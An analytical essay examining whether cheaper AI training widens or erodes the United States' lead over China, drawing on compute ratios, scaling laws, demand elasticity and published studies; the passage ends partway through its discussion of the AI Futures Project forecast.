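# Do Efficiency Gains in AI Training Speed Up or Slow Down the Race Between States?

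## What efficiency, compute and a lead mean

To train an AI model, a developer runs large amounts of data through computer chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, and chip makers keep selling chips that perform more operations per dollar, so training a model to a given ability gets cheaper over time. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

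The United States and China are competing to have the most capable models. Cheaper training could help the side that is behind by making it less expensive to catch up, or it could help the side that is ahead, which can spend the savings on a bigger model. It could also ease the pressure on both. Which of these happens depends partly on facts and partly on what one means by a "lead" and a "faster" race.

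### From money to ability

Money turns into ability through three factors that multiply:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

For the second factor, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as the benchmark in *GATE* (2025), its economic model of AI automation. The model uses a price of about $30,000 per chip and a yearly output of roughly 3 × 10²² operations. At that price, $30 million buys a thousand chips, which can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year if they never idle. (GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.) Real projects cost more because they also need buildings, power, cooling, networking and staff.

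Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets per operation, and it improves with better methods and data. To measure it, one picks a base year and estimates how many operations that year's methods would have needed for the same result. Epoch AI calls the operations actually performed "physical FLOP" and the base-year equivalent "effective FLOP". If the base year's methods needed three times as many operations as today's, then 3 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP equal 9 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

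Yearly growth rates multiply in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year and algorithms by about 3. A developer's effective compute would then grow 3.9-fold a year on a flat budget, or 7.8-fold if it also doubled its budget. The algorithmic figure is the less certain of the two, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate.

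Developers have to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware, but a better algorithm, as *GATE* points out, raises the value of every chip they already own. This difference matters when one government restricts the other's chip purchases, because developers can adopt a better algorithm without importing hardware.

Effective compute is a convenient but crude measure, because it reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number even though a method's value can depend on who uses it. Researchers rate a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra compute that would have brought the same improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which "mixture of experts", a way of building models, has a gain of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵.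 Such methods, called scale-dependent innovations, favour whoever trains the largest models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found this pattern in small experiments. Methods expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5, while methods expected to need scale did harm in the smallest models and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. Experiments of that size can show the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its strength at the frontier.

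Most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments rather than training, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A bigger budget for research compute therefore helps a developer both build larger models and find more efficiency gains through experiments.

### Who is racing, and for what

The frontier developers are firms working under two governments, those of the United States and China. President Trump's guests at a White House meeting with AI executives in September 2026 included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The governments decide who may buy which chips and how much oversight the firms face. According to Basu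 (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), Washington's terms in September amounted to pressing ahead and letting the firms police themselves.

Security is a large part of why governments care about a lead in AI. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, such as finding exploitable software flaws or helping to design biological weapons, to appear mostly in the models that take the most compute. Whoever has the strongest model may be able to patch its own systems before others can attack them with weaker models. In some contests, a slight advantage also brings most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues give automated trading and lawsuits as examples, and the same may well be true of some parts of conflict between states.

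Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In an earlier essay, he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and China's commerce ministry objected, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial stake in the argument because it competes with the Chinese firms that such a ban would hold back. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the commentator Bauschard finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities a lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

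The first question has no settled answer, and the two sides may want different things. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese firms could aim for cheap models rather than the most capable ones. "By how much" and "for how long" can at least be defined.

### Four things "speeding up the race" can mean

People who say that efficiency speeds up the race may mean that the frontier advances faster, so that next year's best model is further ahead of this year's. They may also mean that contestants spend more, that more contestants can take part, or that leads shrink. These meanings are often confused, and a single efficiency gain can speed up the race in one sense and slow it in another.

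Suppose every developer learns on the same day of a method that halves the operations needed to reach any given ability. If they all keep their budgets the same, the frontier jumps forward. More firms can afford last year's abilities, but the leader's compute is still the same multiple of the follower's.

Now suppose the leader decides that a dollar of compute has become a better buy and doubles its budget. Economists call it a rebound when total use of a resource rises after people learn to use it more efficiently. The frontier moves faster still, spending goes up, and the leader's multiple doubles unless the follower responds. Fewer firms can afford the frontier, even though more than ever can afford what was the frontier a year ago. Whether the number of contenders has grown depends on whether one counts the firms that can afford today's frontier or last year's.

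The leader could also keep the saving and halve its budget. The frontier would then move no faster than before, and a follower that keeps spending would close half the gap in compute. The same technical advance can lead to any of these three outcomes, depending on what the developers do with the money.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The standard model, by Pilz and colleagues, relates investment to performance through two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations, *b = f_h(i)*, where *f_h* represents the price-performance of hardware. That budget yields performance *p = f_a(b)*, where *f_a* represents algorithmic efficiency. Combining the two gives *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. Both functions improve over time, so the same investment yields better performance each year.

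Performance here means a direct technical measure. A common one for language models is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training (lower is better). It is an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

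On a graph of performance against investment, efficiency gains shift the curve each year. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys every developer more performance (the performance effect). Both effects come from the same shift, so a gain that everyone shares will normally bring both. The access effect also means that a rule with a compute threshold, which applies only above a fixed amount of training compute, misses more and more models at a given level of performance.

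The paper then follows three kinds of developer: large investors who push the frontier, secondary developers with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. At first none of them can reach "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary developer, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities the others cannot reach. New capabilities therefore appear first with the biggest spenders, while older ones spread. In their plainer summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz conclude that efficiency gains do not erode leads "in any straightforward way".

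The result depends on three simplifications, which the authors go on to relax:

- Investment stays constant. In practice large investors have raised theirs faster than others, which widens their lead.
- Everyone receives each efficiency gain. In practice frontier firms have grown secretive. OpenAI published the architecture and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. This too helps the leader.
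- Developers have only the abilities of models they train themselves. In practice a follower can download a model whose owner has released it, or steal one. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger one's outputs. All of these help the follower.

A ceiling on useful performance would also help the follower. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now improves that accuracy very little. A leader near such a ceiling can't improve much further, and the access effect lets everyone else catch up.

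The model has limits when applied to states. The paper describes its curves as conceptual and makes no claim about their slopes, so the model gives the order in which developers reach a given capability but not the time between them. Its categories of developer also fit slightly poorly, because its secondary developers do not try to advance the frontier, whereas some Chinese firms plainly do. Two large investors with unequal budgets would be a closer match.

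### How far ahead, and for how long

One can state a lead as a compute ratio, the leader's compute divided by the follower's, or as a time lead, the number of months the follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. The two are easy to connect. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's effective compute, each side's effective compute grows by a factor *g* a year, and both receive every gain at once. After *T* years the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of *g^T*. It matches the leader's present level when *g^T = R*, so

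*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

A ratio of 10 is a natural case to try. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, by Epoch AI's figures, and if both sides benefit equally from a new trick, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. The time lead does not stay put:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time lead at R = 3 | Time lead at R = 10 | Time lead at R = 30 |
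|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 24-fold | 4 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 100-fold | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

With the leader's compute held at 10 times the follower's, the lead falls from about 15 months to 9 and then to 6 as growth speeds up. The leader still has the better model on any given day, but the follower catches up to the leader's current level sooner. To keep a 15-month lead when growth rises from 6-fold to 24-fold, the leader would need about 59 times the follower's compute instead of 10. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the gap between the United States and China, which has to be measured.

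Only a sustained rise in the growth rate, *g*, shortens the time lead. A one-time gain that both sides share has no lasting effect on it. Suppose efficiency doubles overnight for both sides and then grows at its old pace. If growth is 6-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's old level about five months sooner, but the leader has also jumped ahead, so the time between them ends up the same.

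If budgets are flat and all growth comes from algorithms, a six-month delay in each new method reaching the follower also adds six months to the time lead. In the first row of the table, the lead would be about 21 months instead of 15. At 100-fold growth, the same delay would double the lead, so secrecy matters more, relative to compute, when progress is fast.

A lead can be measured in time or in capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index of model capability. If the frontier advanced faster, the gap in months could shrink while the gap in points stayed the same.

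The length of a lead in months matters most for safety. Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to others the "critical period", in which governments and firms can prepare defences. A leader can also use its lead as a safety margin, the time or resources it can give to safety without falling behind. Pacing, which means developing frontier models more slowly than resources allow, would use up the same lead time. Amodei (2026) proposes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If a leader with ten times the follower's compute stopped entirely while the follower kept growing 6-fold a year, the follower would draw level in about 15 months. If the follower grew 100-fold a year, it would draw level in six months.

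## The case that cheaper training erodes leads

Some researchers think cheaper training will bring followers close to the leader even if the leader keeps advancing and outspending them. In their view, falling costs let new developers compete, and each further multiplication of compute brings a smaller improvement, so a bigger budget matters less over time. The competitors end up close together, which gives each more reason to hurry.

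### Cheaper entry

In late 2024, the Chinese startup 01.AI said it had trained its Yi-Lightning model for $3 million, compared with estimates of $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, attributes the low cost to a small, high-quality dataset and clever engineering. Yi-Lightning tied with the original GPT-4o for seventh place on a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' ratings.

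Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a newer, more extreme case. The small company, which wants to build coding agents, matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute and for about $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger and beat every publicly available base model (one that has had only pretraining) on loss. Magic estimates that the same result would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's methods.

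Neither company showed that it had reached the frontier. Yi-Lightning ranked behind the newest version of GPT-4, and Magic could not compare its model with the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT because their owners keep them private. Hampton points out that how much this matters depends on what Washington wants. A cheap model somewhat behind the frontier is no great threat if Washington only wants to stay ahead of China, but if it wants to keep China from ever having a certain ability, cheap training offers a way around its chip bans.

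### Why a bigger budget might count for less

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give the fullest argument from diminishing returns. By a "meek" model these MIT researchers mean one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as compute rises:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is pretraining loss and *C* is effective compute. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, *A* · *C*^(−α), shrinks as compute grows. The values *E* = 1.7, *A* = 1070 and α = 0.155 come from earlier work. Because α is so small, doubling compute cuts the removable part by only about 10%, and halving that part takes almost 90 times the compute.

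Two developers then start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers get the full benefit. The meek one goes on spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. Its rival also raises spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After *t* years, the gap in loss is

gap = *A* · *C*₀^(−α) · [3.9^(−α*t*) − 14^(−α*t*)]

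where *C*₀ is the compute they both started with. The rival's term shrinks faster, so at first the gap opens. But both terms are heading for zero, and the gap has to follow them. On these numbers it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the rival is outspending the meek developer 70 to 1. By year ten the rival is spending some 340,000 times as much, and the gap is down to about 0.09.

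The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three. When Gundlach and colleagues slowed or stopped the growth in spending after five years, the gap hardly changed. They also assume that both developers receive every improvement in chips and algorithms at once and learn from the same fixed distribution of text. These assumptions are harder to accept in a contest between states.

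A hobbyist against a giant is also an odd stand-in for China against the United States. A constant compute ratio is a better first guess. Suppose the follower has compute *C* and the leader always has 10*C*. The gap is then

gap = *A* · *C*^(−α) · (1 − 10^(−α))

With α = 0.15, the bracket stays constant at 0.29. If both sides' compute grows a thousandfold, the other factor falls to 1000^(−0.15), or about 35% of its former size. The gap in loss shrinks by the same proportion, even though the leader still has ten times the compute. If compute grows 6-fold a year, this takes just under four years.

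The time lead is still about 15 months, though, and the leader's removable loss is still 29% below the follower's, as it was at the start. Whether the lead has eroded depends on whether absolute or proportional differences matter.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, found that if AI systems needed less data, the access and performance effects would be the same as those of cheaper compute. A shared improvement can narrow the leader's advantage on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as face recognition, where accuracy cannot pass 100%. Suppose the leader is at 98% and the follower at 90%, and the improvement halves everyone's errors. The leader gains one point and the follower five, so the gap falls from eight points to four.

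Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they converted loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, so the gap between the two developers' scores is small at first, then widens, then narrows again.

### The record as it stood in 2025

Abiri, a law professor, brought data to the same conclusion. The target of Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is the idea that a country should drop its safety rules to win the AI race first and tidy up afterwards. That bargain makes sense only if the lead lasts, and Abiri argued that AI leads last months. The main evidence was the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models:

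| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, a ranking by users' votes | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

The gaps closed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributed this mainly to efficiency, with DeepSeek as the main example, but also to open publication and researchers changing jobs.

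The two test results are weaker evidence than they look because MMLU and MATH scores stop at 100%. The gap was likely to close as the best models neared that limit, regardless of how their abilities compared on harder work. The Arena ranking has no such limit, and the competitors have stayed fairly close on it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and Alibaba's had 1,449. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. But convergence has not been steady. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one was only 0.5% in August 2024 but had grown back to 3.3% by March 2026.

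### Do close rivals race harder?

Three months of safety testing uses up an eighth of a two-year lead but three-quarters of a four-month lead. This is why people who expect leads to shrink also expect a more hurried race.

Abiri documents many signs of hurry in both the United States and China. On taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, whose requirements he called onerous and a threat to American leadership. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI and Google, which stood to gain from lighter rules, made similar arguments when they asked for relief from state laws. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept its security assessments and content controls.

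This is good evidence that rivalry makes governments loosen rules, but much weaker evidence that a narrow gap does so more than a wide one. Beijing eased its draft when Chinese models were well behind. By Abiri's figures, the gap on MMLU was still 17.5 points at the end of that year. A follower that is far behind has its own reasons to rush. Short leads can also support restraint, as Abiri argues, because a head start is not worth giving up safety for if a rival will have the same ability within months.

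### A small gap in loss can be a large gap in use

The obvious objection to the diminishing-returns argument is that buyers care about what a model can do, not its loss. Tucker and colleagues raised a version of this objection to their own point about ceilings. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks, on average, before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. The second system can work about ten times as long without a mistake, even though its success rate is less than one percentage point higher.

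Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this into a formula for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish with probability *s* has about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For even odds of success, *H* is 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and 693 at *p* = 0.999. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

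To test real models, they gave each one a list of common words paired with numbers. On every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. Accuracy declined partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them, a problem that models that reason before answering avoided. The formula is therefore too simple, but the experiment supports its main implication, which is that large differences between models don't show up in short tests.

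Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the error rate per step falls roughly in proportion to removable loss, so the length of task a model can manage rises in proportion to *C*^α. If so, a leader with ten times the follower's compute can always handle tasks about 1.4 times as long. When the follower can manage ten hours of work, the leader can manage 14. After both sides' compute grows a thousandfold, they can manage about 28 and 40 hours. The gap in hours has then nearly tripled, even though the gap in loss has shrunk by almost two-thirds.

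This paper is a follow-up to *Meek Models*, written with all three of its authors, and it narrows the original claim considerably. It calls a measure "meek" if two developers' scores on it converge in the long run even when only one of them raises its spending exponentially. Every other measure is "mighty". The paper proves that any measure with an upper limit is meek. Under mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. Test scores and loss are therefore meek, while task length and orders of magnitude of reliability are mighty.

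In their illustration, the length of task that the best models can finish with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months. A developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, so its models' task length doubles about every 13 months and it keeps falling further behind. Yet on any task of fixed length, such as an hour's work, its models' success rate eventually catches up.

OpenAI's record of its own models also suggests that small differences in loss matter. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should compare progress by loss. OpenAI, which is itself a competitor, chose both the test text and the milestones. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These numbers can't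 be compared with those in *Meek Models*, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, but among OpenAI's models a difference of about 0.15 separates GPT-4 from the one that began to produce new mathematics.

The recent pace of improvement is also a problem for the theory. With steady growth in compute and efficiency, the scaling law implies that loss should fall more slowly each year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has instead fallen faster, by 0.156 a year since February 2026 compared with 0.022 a year before. A gap of 0.15 equalled nearly seven years of progress at the old pace and equals about one year at the new pace. This helps a follower only if it can make the same gains. If OpenAI's methods stay inside OpenAI, the faster fall in loss widens the gap.

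*Meek Models* also does not cover what a model learns after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still gain ability about half as fast as the open-weight frontier does. Two countries could therefore have models with the same pretraining loss but noticeably different abilities.

### Contests against an opponent

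A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra computing power no longer matters to anyone who wants to beat a human at chess. Fogelson and colleagues use this example to show what full convergence looks like. Extra computing power can still matter against another chess program, because a slightly stronger program may win most of the games and no fixed level of play is good enough for both sides.

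Some of what states want from AI resembles the first case and some the second. Translations of intercepted messages only have to be good enough, but the skill needed to break into a network depends on how good the AI defending it is. *Meek Models* acknowledges that its conclusion may fail in adversarial settings, where a competitor can win by finding situations its opponent handles badly, and also where models learn from data they generate themselves. Both exceptions cover a lot of what matters at the frontier. Fogelson and colleagues note that where the whole prize goes to whoever is best, the leader can keep taking it however small its advantage becomes.

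### Cheap to run is not cheap to build

Abiri gives figures showing that the cost of training a model to match GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. This is the cost of reaching an old level of ability, and it can fall while the cost of reaching the frontier rises. Abiri also reports that a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) cost $20 in late 2022 and only seven cents about two years later. That 280-fold drop is much larger, but it is in the price of running a model that has already been trained.

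The data in *Meek Models* show the same split. Among models that cost users $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best quickly caught up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the paper instead compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that spread across the field were worth a factor of 7.5. Efficiency mattered far more below the frontier, where major developers cut the compute they needed for a modest fixed score by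 a factor of 50. The paper concludes that developers without access to large amounts of compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. Its data stop before the acceleration of 2026, so the balance between compute and methods may have changed since.

### How the holders reply

Fogelson and colleagues accept that some leads will last, but they defend the argument where they think it matters most, for dangerous abilities. Many of these have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a better model adds comparatively little to the danger. On this view, the leader's superiority hardly matters once the follower's model is dangerous too, and export controls would only delay a rival from gaining such abilities. This is a strong reply about the spread of dangerous abilities, but it does not address which state wins when their best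 systems compete.

They also address the worry about methods that work best at large scale. These methods have the same effect as a faster-growing budget for the leader, but the follower can still catch up on a measure with a ceiling. Budgets also may not keep growing exponentially. If larger models stop earning enough to cover their costs, the compute gap may shrink on its own.

*Meek Models* argues that secret methods would slow the follower down, but that it still catches up eventually so long as some progress reaches everyone. That can take a long time. At the paper's growth rates, a developer with a fixed budget halves its removable loss in a little over three years if it receives every improvement, a little over four without the hardware gains, and about 13 with the hardware gains but none of the new algorithms.

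## The case that savings go into larger efforts and favour the biggest spender

On the opposing view, serious contenders put whatever they save on training back into training because a better model is worth so much more than a good one, and whoever can buy the most chips still wins.

### Amodei on DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Some commentators took DeepSeek's low costs to mean that AI would need fewer chips. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) argues that developers will keep buying more chips.

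The essay starts from a curve with made-up numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 halves the cost of every point on the curve, so 40% now costs $5 million. A developer that had budgeted $10 million could save $5 million, or spend the full $10 million and reach about 46%. Amodei thinks companies typically spend the full budget and then raise it, because the more intelligent system is worth so much. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds such gains, many around 1.2, some around 2 and occasionally one around 10. He guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year.

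By that measure, DeepSeek was roughly on trend. It reported spending $6 million to train V3, the model underneath R1, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. A year of progress should cut the cost fourfold. Amodei also reckoned that V3 was weaker than the American models by a factor of about two in compute, so even an eightfold saving would have been normal. DeepSeek also had ample resources, reportedly including 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion.

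R1 had come close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, which Amodei attributed to timing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected the gaps between companies to widen again as the leaders spent hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

He concluded that AI that outdoes almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, cost at least tens of billions of dollars, and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American firms to have the chips, and China to have them only if export controls failed, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

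Efficiency weakens this last step. If costs fall fourfold a year, an ability that takes $10 billion of chips today takes $1 billion of chips about 20 months later, an amount that smugglers can again obtain. Controls can therefore delay China's access to a given ability but can't prevent it for good. The case for them depends on how much the delay is worth. Amodei suggests that a temporary lead could become lasting, because AI systems can help build better AI systems, but he admits that it is unclear whether American dominance would last.

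### When a lower price raises spending

Whether a saving leads to more spending depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With a constant elasticity ε, if the price falls by a factor of *k*, then

use rises by a factor of *k*^ε, and spending changes by a factor of *k*^(ε − 1)

If the price of effective compute falls to a sixth of its previous level and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, use rises about 14.7-fold (6^1.5) and spending rises about 2.4-fold (14.7/6). At an elasticity of 0.5, use still rises about 2.4-fold, but spending falls to about 41% of its previous level. If the gain comes from better algorithms, chip prices don't change, so chip purchases rise or fall with spending.

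The last column of the table shows what happens to a leader that starts with ten times the follower's compute, if the follower gets the same gain but cannot change its spending.

| Leader's elasticity | Leader's use | Leader's spending | Compute ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4-fold | 0.41-fold | 4 |
| 1 | 6-fold | unchanged | 10 |
| 1.5 | 14.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 24 |

A strong rebound helps the leader here only because the follower can't match it. The follower's investors may refuse to pay, or another government may block its access to chips. If both sides responded with an elasticity of 1.5, the ratio would stay at 10.

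The elasticity is not necessarily above one. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, written soon after R1 came out, notes that more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars mostly saves money. Estimates for computing fall on both sides of one. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects several for rented cloud computers, including 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013 and about 0.5 to 0.9 in other studies.

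In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared companies that host the same open AI model at different prices. A host that charged 1% less had about 1.1% more use. Some of those customers had only switched from another host, so use across the whole market must respond less to price, and they conclude that falling prices do not raise total spending in the short run. They leave the long run open because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

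These studies cover people who run models or rent servers, but Amodei's argument depends on how developers respond to cheaper training, and they may respond quite differently. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This shows that efficiency gains don't have to reduce spending, but they may not have caused the increase, since investors might have paid for larger models anyway.

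Epoch AI's account of the mechanism is more persuasive. DeepSeek's main innovations in V3 should still work in the largest training runs, so they raise the return on those runs. Distillation mostly makes an existing level of ability cheaper to copy, so it gives a leader much less reason to expand.

The savings need not go into one enormous training run. Amodei notes that AI companies own many more chips than they use to train their headline models, and that the rest go mostly to research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Amodei was right that spending would keep rising, but much of each saving probably pays for experiments and for running models for customers rather than for a smarter model straight away.

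### Equal gains, unequal benefits

An efficiency gain that both sides share multiplies their effective compute by the same factor, so a tenfold lead stays tenfold. But the leader may benefit more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues argue that the value of a better system depends on a firm's complementary assets, such as its products and customers. Their example is an improvement that raises users' engagement by 5%. Suppose each user brings in $20 a year and revenue rises in proportion to engagement. A firm with 100 million users would gain $100 million a year, and a firm with 1 million users would gain $1 million. The larger firm can therefore justify spending far more on the next improvement, which is one reason to expect an unequal rebound.

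Data and staff can also favour the biggest spenders. Pilz and colleagues note that firms with large budgets attract top researchers, who often find new methods first, and that a firm with a concentration of high-quality data could gain a considerable advantage. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than they cost outsiders. A firm that builds its model into products people already use can keep its customers after its technical lead shrinks.

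Complementary assets do not all favour the state with more compute. Amodei worries that if Chinese and American models were equally good, China could direct more talent and money towards military uses and draw on its larger industrial base. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) likewise warns that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services. The same improvement could then be worth more to China in drones and more to the United States in software sales.

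### Anthropic's two scenarios

The 2028 paper restates Amodei's case for a time when AI does much of the research. In its first scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese firms from distilling American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing wins customers abroad with cheap systems that are good enough, and its hackers keep their access to critical infrastructure.

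Anthropic's main addition is its claim that algorithmic improvements are "both a function and a multiplier of compute", because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. If so, cheaper training would result partly from the leader's compute and would not threaten its lead. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also says that with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector.

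Some independent evidence supports the link between compute and discovery. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past algorithmic advances. However, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that in AI research, thinking can replace compute more easily than economists' estimates from other fields suggest.

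A formula shows how much is at stake. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With equal staff and ten times the research compute, a leader would make progress 2.8 times as fast. If the follower's algorithms improved threefold in a year, the leader's would improve about 22-fold, and a tenfold lead in effective compute would grow to about 74-fold. The lead compounds like this only if the follower doesn't get the leader's methods. Nothing like this has happened between the United States and China. Anthropic describes Chinese models as "not far behind" and cites estimates that the American lead is at least several months. It thinks Chinese labs have stayed close through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, as well as talent.

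### The forecast in *Why America Wins*

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) makes a more modest version of this case. In the group's scenario "AI 2027", AI soon takes over AI research, and China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The essay defends that forecast about China. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expects little change through 2027.

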